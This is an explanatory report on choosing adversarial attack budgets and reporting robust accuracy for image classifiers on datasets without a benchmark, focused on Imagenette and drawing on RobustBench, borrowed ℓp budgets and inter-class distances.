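# Evaluating adversarial defences on image datasets without a robustness benchmark: choosing attack budgets and reporting results

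## What a robustness score means, and what is missing without a benchmark

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, without changing its true label. A photograph of a church with a little carefully chosen noise still shows a church, but an image classifier may label it a garbage truck. A defence is any change to a classifier, or to its training, meant to prevent such errors. To score a defence, an evaluator attacks the defended classifier and counts the test images it still labels correctly. That count depends heavily on how large a change the attacker may make. Researchers have agreed on a limit for a few datasets, but evaluators have to choose their own for most others, including Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection.

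### Budgets, norms and robust accuracy

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. In the most studied threat models, the attacker knows the classifier completely (the "white-box" setting) and may change every pixel value, as long as the change as a whole stays within a budget ε.

A norm measures the size of the change as a whole. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts four of them by +0.02, −0.02, +0.01 and 0, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 0.02, an ℓ2 size of √(0.0004 + 0.0004 + 0.0001) = 0.03, and an ℓ1 size of 0.05. It is within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) but exceeds one of 4/255 (about 0.016).

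A budget can't be interpreted without its norm and pixel scale, and researchers are careless about the scale. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models give up, writes ε = 8 where most papers write 8/255. In *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2022) attack classifiers of handwritten digits at ε = 0.7 and classifiers of CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, at ε = 15. The value of 15 makes sense only on the 0–255 scale.

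*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the main public benchmark of robust image classifiers, formally defines the score. For an image x with true label y, a perturbation δ succeeds if it lies in the allowed set and the classifier's top class for x + δ is not y. Under a norm budget, the allowed set is every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Since δ = 0 is always allowed, an image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as an error, so robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed test images.

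### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because it requires the classifier to be correct under all perturbations within the budget. Croce and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so in practice evaluators run attacks. A standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image to increase the classifier's loss and projects the result back into the budget. If an attack finds a successful perturbation, the classifier is certainly not robust on that image, but if it finds none, the evaluator counts the image as robust even though a better search might have found one.

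Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, put this in terms of distances. Let r(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong on x, and let d(x) be the size of the smallest one an attack has found. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest such perturbation instead of working at a fixed budget. An attack cannot find one smaller than r(x), so d(x) ≥ r(x). The measured share of images with d(x) > ε is therefore at least as large as the true robust accuracy at budget ε, which is the share with r(x) > ε. A high score may mean a strong defence or a weak attack, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone.

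In a tutorial, Croce and colleagues test one robust model on 50 CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The model classifies 46 of the clean images correctly (92%). Plain PGD leaves 29 correct (58%). A version of PGD that sets its own step sizes leaves 27 (54%), and the same method with a different loss function breaks one more, lowering the score to 52%. The model is the same throughout, so the drop from 58% to 52% comes from the change in attacks.

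Each broken image comes with a perturbation as proof, so further attacks can lower the number of images counted as robust but never raise it. This holds only if the evaluator counts an image as broken when any attack breaks it, because an attack that is stronger on average may still miss images that a weaker one broke. The images also have to stay the same. This model scores 59.53% on the benchmark's own evaluation, above the tutorial's 52%, because the tutorial's 50 images are a small sample.

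The gap between attacks can be much wider in relative terms. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) tests Imagenette classifiers trained on small synthetic versions of the dataset. One classifier has 67.6% clean accuracy, but at 4/255 its accuracy falls to 8.4% under a single-step attack, 2.6% under PGD and 1.4% under CW.

Published defences have lost far more than that. One CIFAR-10 defence, "k-Winners-Take-All", had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. Croce and colleagues measured 18.5% with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and 7.4% after restarting one of the four 30 times. Such drops often result from gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attack without making the model robust. The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the particular defence. Adaptive attacks can also change which model ranks first. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10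 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks, one model would have led with 75.28% under AutoAttack, but attacks adapted to its unusual component lowered its score to 73.10%, behind a rival at 73.71%.

Certification methods give a lower bound on true robust accuracy by proving that no allowed perturbation can change the model's answer on a given image. Croce and colleagues leave them out of the benchmark because this bound is often far below the true value, especially for models not trained with certification in mind. For one CIFAR-10 leaderboard entry that was trained that way, the proven lower bound of 32.24% is close to the upper bound of 32.64% from AutoAttack, but the model's clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

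### What an established benchmark fixes

By the time RobustBench appeared, there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. The benchmark removes most of the choices that made the defences' scores hard to compare. Each leaderboard uses one dataset, one norm and one budget (for ℓ∞, 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet), and the attack is AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune.

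To be admitted to the benchmark, a defence must meet three technical conditions, which exclude designs that tend to defeat standard attacks without being robust. A public paper must describe the method, and its authors must share the trained model with the maintainers, though not necessarily with the public. The maintainers then rerun the evaluation. They can list a model temporarily without having received it, but they mark its score as unverified. If anyone finds an attack that reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the maintainers record the lower figure in a separate column for the best known robust accuracy. Notes beside the entries record extra training data and departures from the standard budget.

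With a benchmark in place, a reader can interpret a single score. Suppose a new CIFAR-10 defence scores 55% at the standard ℓ∞ budget. It would rank 60th on RobustBench's list of 99 entries as of April 2026, almost 19 points below the best model. The bottom entry, an ordinary classifier with 94.78% clean accuracy, scores zero. Imagenette has no such list, so a reader can't place a 55% score there in the same way.

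Readers also can't judge a score on one dataset by the scores typical of another. With the same architecture and attack budget, one training method reaches 70.69% on CIFAR-10 but only 42.66% on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard. The images in the two datasets are the same size, but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of 10.

The benchmark also supplies models through its Model Zoo, which lets anyone load a robust classifier in a couple of lines of code. Researchers use it for much more than ranking defences. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for instance, took the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models from the leaderboard and dropped seven that were too closely related to the four models at the centre of the study, which left 17 robust classifiers independent of those four. Without a shared collection, a researcher would have had to gather or train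 them.

As of May 2026, however, the package page that Croce and colleagues maintain listed models only for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and not for Imagenette. The three listed datasets all have ℓ∞ lists, only CIFAR-10 has an ℓ2 list, and none has an ℓ1 list. Separate lists cover fog, blur and other corruptions that involve no attacker. The original plan was to add datasets and threat models to the leaderboard only once they "become widely accepted in the community".

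### Imagenette

Jeremy Howard released Imagenette in 2019 as a quick test of whether an idea for training image classifiers might work at all. It contains ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart: tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), church, parachute, garbage truck, gas pump, chain saw, golf ball, French horn and cassette player. The current version has 9,469 training images and 3,925 validation images, which most papers use as the test set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The Imagenette split changed in December 2019, but the older version, with a much smaller validation set, stayed available for download, so two results reported on Imagenette may not come from the same test images.

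The pictures are ImageNet photographs, with an average size of 469×387 pixels according to *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023). Howard distributes them at full size and in two smaller versions, with the shorter side at 320 or 160 pixels. Papers also differ in the input size they use. *Top-Down Networks* (2020) used 128×128 pixels, *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) used the 160-pixel version, and *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) used 224×224.

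Researchers choose Imagenette mainly because it offers realistic photographs and takes little compute. Compute matters more in robustness research than in most work because the standard defence, adversarial training, generates new adversarial examples throughout training, and each one requires extra passes through the network. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) already avoided full ImageNet for this reason and grouped some of its classes into an eight-class problem. Siddiqui and Breuel could keep their CIFAR-10 training settings on Imagenette, with seven PGD steps for each adversarial example, but on ImageNet they needed eight GPUs and a shortcut that takes a single step. *PatchGuard* (2020), which defends against attacks confined to one patch of the image, used Imagenette alongside ImageNet for "a more comprehensive defense evaluation".

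A defence can also look more robust on ten easy classes than it would on a harder task. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) tested several defences on Imagenette and then repeated some of the experiments on 1,000 random ImageNet images. As the attack budget grew, the accuracy of the effective defences hardly changed on Imagenette but fell noticeably on ImageNet, where the defences also reduced accuracy more when there was no attack. The broad trends were the same on both datasets, but accuracy on Imagenette was a poor guide to accuracy on ImageNet. ImageNet's leaderboard is therefore no substitute for one on Imagenette, even though Imagenette's photographs come from ImageNet.

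### What the evaluator has to decide

On a dataset like this the evaluator makes five decisions that a benchmark would otherwise have made:

- The budget, with its norm. Siddiqui and Breuel trained with 8/255 on Imagenette and 4/255 on ImageNet, so the same photographs got two budgets in one paper. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* gives Imagenette results at both. One possible guide is the inter-class distance, meaning the distance between an image and the nearest image of a different class.
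- The sweep, a set of evaluations of the same model at several budgets. Someone has to choose where it starts and stops, and how far apart the budgets lie.
- The comparison models. There is no Imagenette model zoo, so the evaluator must train or adapt the models that show whether a score is good.
- The attack settings. Siddiqui and Breuel ran 200 steps of PGD from a single start and acknowledged that stronger attacks exist. That was reasonable for their purpose, which was to compare layers within a network, but it makes their absolute scores a poor baseline for anyone else.
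- The form of the report, including the image size and the split, which a leaderboard's readers can usually look up.

The budget does the most damage when the choice is careless or self-serving. Imagine an Imagenette defence with these scores, all invented, under one and the same ℓ∞ attack:

| Budget | 0 (clean) | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 92% | 88% | 81% | 62% | 24% | 1% |

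Without a benchmark to fix the attack budget, two people could honestly measure the same model and reach different conclusions about its defence. The defence's inventor could test at 2/255 and report that the model keeps 81% accuracy under attack, while a critic could test at 16/255 and call the defence useless.

The accuracy of real models drops just as steeply when the attack budget grows. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) describes an ImageNet classifier, adversarially trained at 4/255, that scores 67.1% on clean images, 38.1% under attack at 4/255 and 12.6% at 8/255.

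Testing every defence at the same budget makes the comparison fairer, but the choice of budget can still determine which defence ranks first. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against budget, and the curves of two models can cross. When Scionis and colleagues moved the budget away from RobustBench's standard values, nearly every defence changed rank. Under ℓ∞ attacks, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by five or more places.

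## Budgets borrowed from other datasets

When a dataset has no agreed attack budget, evaluators usually borrow one from a dataset that has. The table shows the budgets they encounter most often, for pixels scaled to [0,1]. MNIST is a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Usual input size | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28 | 0.3 | no single value | no single value |
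| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 224×224, colour | 4/255 | 3.0 | no single value (6 to 255 in use) |

Copying a budget from another dataset makes sense if the reason for choosing it also holds for the new dataset, but the reasons behind most of these budgets are weak.

### Where the values came from

The ℓ∞ budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 spread along with trained models. In 2017, Aleksander Mądry and colleagues released classifiers adversarially trained at 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. By 2020, according to Croce and colleagues, researchers commonly tested new ℓ∞ attacks on these classifiers and on those of one other group. A model trained at 8/255 is most naturally attacked at 8/255, so anyone who downloaded it had a default budget for their attacks.

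In 2018 members of Mądry's own group used other values for CIFAR-10, training classifiers at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and at an ℓ2 budget of 0.314 instead of 0.5.

RobustBench then fixed 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Its maintainers wanted test budgets to match the budgets that defenders train with, partly because critics had faulted an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for ignoring training budgets and using excessively large perturbations. Matching the budgets is fair to the defences, but it makes the convention circular, because the leaderboard tests at 8/255 to match the budget researchers train with, which they choose to match the leaderboard.

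Croce and colleagues take their budgets from the literature and give one reason for the sizes, which is that they were chosen "such that the true label should stay the same" for every ordinary input. They offer no measurement or citation for this. Even if this is true, it only sets an upper limit on the budget. A budget of 2/255 preserves labels at least as well as one of 8/255, so label preservation doesn't explain why the field settled on 8/255 rather than 4/255 or 2/255. Scionis and colleagues call the benchmark's single budget arbitrary.

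ImageNet budgets have a similar history. Siddiqui and Breuel use 4/255 "as per the common practice". *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) uses classifiers trained at 4/255 and at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, and credits the original versions of both to Logan Engstrom and colleagues, who released them in 2019. Papers agree less on the ℓ2 budget than on the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) also tests ImageNet models at 4/255, but uses an ℓ2 budget of 2.

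There is no ℓ1 convention for ImageNet at all. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets the attacker turn 12 pixel values from 0 all the way to 1, or spread the same total change more thinly. On the CIFAR datasets 12 is a common choice, but the ImageNet values differ by a factor of more than 40:

- *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) uses 12 for CIFAR and 6 for ImageNet.
- *Mind the box* (2021) uses 12 for CIFAR-100 and 60 for ImageNet.
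- *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* uses 255 for ImageNet.
- *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses 10 and 20 for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and 20 and 255 for a robust one.

The choice of budget determines how robust a model appears to a reader. In *Mind the box*, an ImageNet classifier trained for ℓ2 robustness drops from 56.6% clean accuracy to 40.3% at an ℓ1 budget of 60. A similar classifier in the fine-tuning paper drops from 58.7% to 14.0% at an ℓ1 budget of 255.

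The 6 in the list shows how a paper can misapply a convention it borrows. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* halves all three of its CIFAR budgets for ImageNet and cites RobustBench's settings, but RobustBench halves only the ℓ∞ budget and has no ℓ1 or ℓ2 leaderboard for ImageNet. Halving the ℓ2 budget gives 0.25, a twelfth of the 3.0 used to train Engstrom's models.

### Imagenette between two conventions

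Imagenette's photographs come from ImageNet, which points to 4/255. It has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, and researchers often use it in the same role, as a quick test bed, which points to 8/255. Four papers show how differently people have resolved this:

| Work | ℓ∞ budget on Imagenette | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and Breuel | 8/255 | training settings carried over from CIFAR-10 |
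| *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* | 2/255 in the main results | an earlier protocol for the same kind of study |
| *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* | 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255 | a range of attack strengths |
| *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* | not stated for the test; 8/255 to 12/255 in training | variety in the training attacks |

None of these choices is based on a property of Imagenette. Siddiqui and Breuel worked with 224×224 photographs but kept the budget they had used for 32×32 images. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* uses small synthetic ("distilled") training sets and applies the same 2/255 budget to CIFAR, 64×64 Tiny-ImageNet and 128×128 Imagenette images.

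That study justifies 2/255 only by citing the earlier protocol, but there is also a practical reason for the choice. Classifiers trained on a few hundred synthetic images are fragile. One with 67.6% clean accuracy on Imagenette falls to 20.6% under PGD at 2/255, and a larger budget would leave even less accuracy to compare.

*Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* doesn't state the attack budget for its Imagenette tests, which makes the results nearly unusable for anyone else. With one architecture, its method scores 38.01% under PGD, against 30.68% for the best rival. That comparison may be sound, but a later researcher whose method scores 45% can't tell whether it is an improvement.

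Budgets also vary across other small subsets of ImageNet. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) trains at 4/255 on ImageNet-10. Restricted ImageNet (2018) groups ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, and its creators trained on it with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005, about 1.3/255, and an ℓ2 budget of 1. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) tests an undefended model on the same dataset at budgets from 0.25/255 to 1.25/255. Across these subsets, researchers have trained with ℓ∞ budgets from 1.3/255 to 12/255, even though the photographs all come from ImageNet.

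By 2019, some of the researchers who introduced Restricted ImageNet were training on it at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, the same as on full ImageNet. Their results show that a shared budget does little to make scores comparable. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 3.0, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (a standard image classifier) had 81.91% accuracy on Restricted ImageNet, while the same architecture, also trained at 3.0, had 35.16% on ImageNet. Their clean accuracies were 92.39% and 57.90%, so the attack removed about a ninth of the accuracy on Restricted ImageNet, which has broader classes, and well over a third on ImageNet. Imagenette scores at ImageNet's budget may not be comparable with ImageNet scores for the same reason.

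A borrowed budget can also be too large to tell defences apart. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) compared several kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species that has no RobustBench leaderboard. They trained at 8/255 on all three datasets and tested with AutoAttack at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. On CIFAR-10, five training methods applied to one architecture scored between 23.0% and 35.1% at 8/255. On the birds, at 224×224 pixels, six variants scored between 1.1% and 5.6% at 8/255 and between 22.2% and 35.3% at 2/255. If they had tested only at CIFAR-10's budget of 8/255, every method would have looked like a failure on the birds.

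### Converting a budget to another image size

Papers have used Imagenette at 128, 160 and 224 pixels, and the same ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget allows a different average change per pixel value at each size. A square colour image of width w has d = 3w² pixel values, so a perturbation δ has a root-mean-square change of ‖δ‖₂/√d per value. To keep that change the same on a larger image, the ℓ2 budget has to grow in proportion to √d, and therefore to the width.

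Suppose someone doubles an image's width and height by turning each pixel into a 2×2 block, and enlarges the perturbation in the same way. The picture and the noise look the same, only bigger. Each change now appears four times, so the ℓ1 norm is four times as large and the ℓ2 norm is twice as large (√4 = 2). The ℓ∞ norm stays the same, because the largest change to any single value is the same.

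The next table applies these rules to CIFAR-10's budgets. Its last two columns give the largest ℓ2 norm a perturbation can have within an ℓ∞ budget of ε. This maximum is ε√d, reached when every value changes by the full ε.

| Width | Values per image | ℓ2, scaled from 0.5 | ℓ1, scaled from 12 | Longest ℓ2 within 4/255 | Longest ℓ2 within 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
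| 128 | 49,152 | 2.0 | 192 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| 160 | 76,800 | 2.5 | 300 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 224 | 150,528 | 3.5 | 588 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

The conventional budgets for ImageNet don't follow a single rule. The ℓ2 budget of 3.0 is close to the scaled value of 3.5. The same scaling would keep the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255, but the conventional budget is 4/255. The ℓ1 budgets in use range from 6 to 255, all far below the scaled value of 588.

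An evaluator who runs Imagenette at 160 pixels therefore has four ℓ2 budgets that look defensible. Two are copied unchanged, 0.5 from CIFAR-10 and 3.0 from ImageNet. Scaled to the new width, they become 2.5 and 2.1, which are close enough that either would do. The unchanged 0.5 is the one to avoid as a main budget, because it allows only a fifth of the average change per value that it allows on CIFAR-10.

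Scaling keeps only the average change constant. On a 224-pixel image, the attacker can use an enlarged version of a 32-pixel perturbation or much finer patterns, and the model has to withstand all of them. That might justify a smaller ℓ∞ budget for larger images, but not the specific reduction from 8/255 to 4/255. RobustBench does not apply such a rule within ImageNet, where it tests models at 4/255 whatever their input resolution.

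The last two columns also don't convert an ℓ∞ budget into an equivalent ℓ2 one. On CIFAR-10, the 8/255 budget allows perturbations with ℓ2 length up to 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But the ℓ2 budget allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, about sixteen times the 8/255 limit. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so a score under one norm doesn't bound the score under the other, and each norm needs its own evaluation.

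### The objection that 8/255 is too strong

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) doubt that 8/255 was a good choice even for CIFAR-10. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, they argue that AutoAttack at this budget changes images so much that a simple detector could catch nearly all the altered images, and that results on small images do not carry over to larger ones.

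They trained classifiers without adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and versions of ImageNet and a face dataset at 32, 64 and 128 pixels. They attacked these classifiers with AutoAttack and five other methods, and trained a detector to separate attacked images from clean ones. The detector applies a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into coarse and fine patterns, and feeds the strength of each pattern to a simple classifier. One version of the detector works on the image itself and another on the attacked classifier's internal feature maps.

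Their measure is the share of all images on which the attack both fools the classifier and escapes the detector. For AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a random forest as the detector's classifier, the results were:

| Budget | Fooled the classifier | Also escaped the image detector | Also escaped the feature detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 9.8% | 15.1% |
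| 1/255 | 56.4% | 14.9% | 18.8% |

Of the four budgets, 1/255 would work best for an attacker who had to avoid these detectors, even though it failed to fool the classifier on almost half of the images. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, succeeded every time and escaped the image detector on 53.3% of images, which means the detector did no better than guessing.

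AutoAttack's images were also easier to detect at larger sizes. On ImageNet at 8/255, the share that evaded the image detector fell from 11.0% at 32 pixels to 4.3% at 64 and 0.7% at 128, while DeepFool's share stayed near 50% at all three sizes. The objection also applies to ImageNet's usual budget of 4/255. At that budget and 128 pixels, 17.0% of AutoAttack's images evaded the image detector, but only 0.3% evaded the feature detector.

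These numbers support a narrower claim than the one Lorenz and colleagues make. Their classifiers had no defence, and AutoAttack fooled the CIFAR-10 one on every image at 4/255, so 8/255 was at least twice what the attack needed. RobustBench mostly ranks models trained to withstand 8/255, and smaller perturbations often fail against them. The comparison with DeepFool also partly reflects perturbation size, since DeepFool aims for the smallest change and AutoAttack had a large budget. On ImageNet at 128 pixels and 1/255, AutoAttack evaded the image detector on 47.3% of images, about as often as DeepFool, although the feature detector still caught most of AutoAttack's images.

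More seriously, Lorenz and colleagues describe no adaptive attack, meaning one that targets the classifier and the detector together. Their near-zero rates apply only to an attacker who does not know that the detector exists.

For the benchmark, Croce and colleagues want budgets at which the true label stays the same, and they do not require the change to the image to go unnoticed. This suggests an answer to the objections that changes of 8/255 can be detected. A classifier that mislabels a visibly noisy photograph has made a mistake even if a detector flags the image. Detectability counts against 8/255 only if the evaluator claims to model an attacker who has to stay hidden.

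There is also some evidence from people for that claim. Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 participants to judge whether bird photographs had been altered. Each saw ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four attacked at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They almost always missed the smallest changes, but most noticed those at 4/255, and more than 80% did at 8/255. The participants had seen examples and knew what to look for, so people who aren't expecting an attack would probably notice less. Still, the images were 224×224, a common size for Imagenette, so an Imagenette paper that calls 8/255 "imperceptible" would need its own evidence.

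### What a borrowed budget can justify

Borrowing a budget makes sense for comparing a result with earlier work. Someone who wants to compare a new Imagenette defence with Siddiqui and Breuel's models should test at 8/255 with 224-pixel images, and someone working on distilled datasets should include 2/255 at 128 pixels. The input size, test images and attack must also match, or the results will seem comparable when they aren't. Rerunning the earlier model can give a more useful comparison than copying its published score, especially where the earlier attack was weak.

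A paper that borrows a budget for comparison should give that as its reason. For example, it could say "We test at 8/255 to compare with earlier Imagenette results", which a reader can check. Calling 8/255 "the standard budget" would be misleading, because it is standard for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette has no standard. It would also suggest that a score of 55% means what it would mean on CIFAR-10's leaderboard. The gap between 81.91% and 35.16% at one shared ℓ2 budget shows how wrong that assumption can be.

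Precedent also can't show that every perturbation within the budget preserves the true label on the new images. The assertion that CIFAR-10's budgets preserve labels applies to different images at a different size. An evaluator who wants to rely on this has to check it on the new dataset.

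## The largest budget at which the label still holds

An attack budget needs an upper limit because robust accuracy compares predictions on perturbed images with the original labels, which makes sense only while the images still show the same thing. If the budget is large enough for an attacker to paint a parachute over a golf ball, a classifier that still predicts "golf ball" is wrong, but robust accuracy counts the prediction as correct.

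Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define an invariance-based adversarial example as an image whose true label changes under a perturbation while the model's answer stays the same. They write the limit for an image x as ε*(x), the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people assign x to a different class. Because ε*(x) depends on what people see, nobody can compute it from the pixels alone, but evaluators can estimate it from the distances between images in the dataset or by showing perturbed images to people.

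### Distances between classes

If two images of different classes are close together in pixel space, a small perturbation can turn one into the other. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, use this to judge which perturbations are small. They define the inter-class distance as the perturbation needed to change an image's correct class, and estimate it from the nearest image with a different label. An evaluator can measure it in four steps:

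1. Resize the images to the classifier's input size and scale the pixel values to [0,1].
2. Remove duplicates and corrupt images.
3. For each image, compute the distance to every image of a different class, in the norm of the attack, and keep the smallest.
4. Record the smallest of these values over the whole dataset, and also how they are distributed.

Risse and colleagues used 98,139 images from Tiny ImageNet and 10,000 from each of the other datasets below. This report adds the last column, which is half the ℓ∞ distance.

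| Dataset | Image size | Smallest ℓ∞ | Smallest ℓ2 | Smallest ℓ1 | Half of ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 0.88 | 3.03 | 19.16 | 0.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 28×28, grey | 0.36 | 2.00 | 24.87 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 0.27 | 3.61 | 130.77 | 0.135 |
| German traffic signs | 32×32, colour | 0.07 | 0.90 | 31.46 | 0.035 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64×64, colour | 0.27 | 5.24 | 369.29 | 0.135 |

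No classifier can be robust on two images with different labels once the budget ε reaches half the distance between them. Let x and x′ be the images, D the distance between them, and m = (x + x′)/2 their midpoint. Then ‖m − x‖ = ‖m − x′‖ = D/2, so an attacker with a budget of at least D/2 may turn either image into m. The image m is valid because the average of two values between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1. The classifier can give m only one label, which must be wrong for x or for x′.

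For CIFAR-10 this puts the limit at about 0.135 (34/255), and for traffic signs at about 0.035 (9/255). Risse and colleagues give a higher figure for CIFAR-10, saying that a classifier has to trade accuracy against robustness from about 0.25, where one image can become another. But an attacker doesn't need to turn one image fully into the other, because the budgets around the two images already overlap at the halfway point.

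The table also shows how a budget borrowed from another dataset can be too large. Traffic-sign images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, so someone might copy CIFAR-10's ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But half the smallest ℓ2 distance between traffic signs of different classes is 0.45, so no classifier could reach 100% robust accuracy at 0.5.

This conflict disappears when the budget is below half the smallest distance between images of different classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier gets all of them right at any budget below r. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest image. If an input is within ε of an image, the triangle inequality puts it at least 2r − ε from every image of another class, which is more than ε whenever ε < r. This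 classifier has to know all the images in advance, so the proof doesn't show how to train one. As a demonstration, Yang and colleagues trained a network on the CIFAR-10 test images themselves, and it reached 99.99% accuracy under attack at 8/255.

### Measuring it properly

Yang and colleagues also measured ℓ∞ distances on full training sets, including those of Restricted ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

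| Dataset | Nearest pair within the training set | Half of that | Nearest pair between test and training sets | Budget in their experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 27/255 | 0.220 | 8/255 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 12/255 | 0.110 | 8/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 23/255 | 0.224 | 1.3/255 |

Their CIFAR-10 value is smaller than Risse and colleagues' 0.27, at least partly because they searched 50,000 images instead of 10,000. Adding images can reduce the distance between the nearest pair but never increase it. The half-distance is therefore likely to be too generous for small datasets such as Imagenette, which has far fewer images than CIFAR-10.

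Restricted ImageNet is the closest of these datasets to Imagenette, since both consist of ImageNet photographs in a handful of classes. Its half-distance of 23/255 is well above both budgets people usually borrow for Imagenette, 4/255 and 8/255. But this figure is specific to Yang and colleagues' version of the images, which they shrank to 64×64 pixels. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) gives a distance of 0.235 instead of 0.180 for the training set of Restricted ImageNet, which would raise the half-distance to 30/255.

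Image size can change the result. ℓ∞ distances tend to fall as images get smaller, because shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, and the average of several differences can't exceed the largest of them. An evaluator who runs Imagenette at 160 pixels should therefore measure distances at that size. Comparing every validation image with every training image means about 37 million pairs, which takes much less compute than adversarial training.

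Duplicates need to be removed first, because an image that appears under two different labels makes the smallest distance zero. Yang and colleagues found one such image in SVHN and three in Restricted ImageNet, where the same pet photographs were labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. They also removed a few noisy examples, including an SVHN image with an obviously wrong label. *OCCAM* (2024) reports four duplicates with conflicting labels among 40,000 Tiny ImageNet images. The evaluator should list every image removed, since removing a valid pair just because it is close would raise the limit artificially.

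The smallest distance also depends on a single pair. At a budget just above half that distance, a classifier may have to misclassify one image out of thousands, which hardly affects its score. The average CIFAR-10 test image is 0.479 from the nearest training image of another class, and half of that is about 61/255. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the argument from one pair to a whole training set, and bounds the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at a given budget. The best robust models make far more errors than these bounds require, even at small budgets, so overlap between the classes doesn't explain their low scores.

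### Why the distance is a loose ceiling

The half-distance argument gives the budget at which a perfect score becomes impossible, but people may stop seeing the original class at a smaller budget. A dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the pictures that people could recognise, so a perturbed image can look like another class long before it gets near another image in the dataset.

A check by Yang and colleagues suggests that these distances have little to do with what the pictures show. When they gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, the smallest distance between images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125, but the average distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. A typical image is therefore about as far, in ℓ∞ distance, from another class as from an arbitrary group of other photographs.

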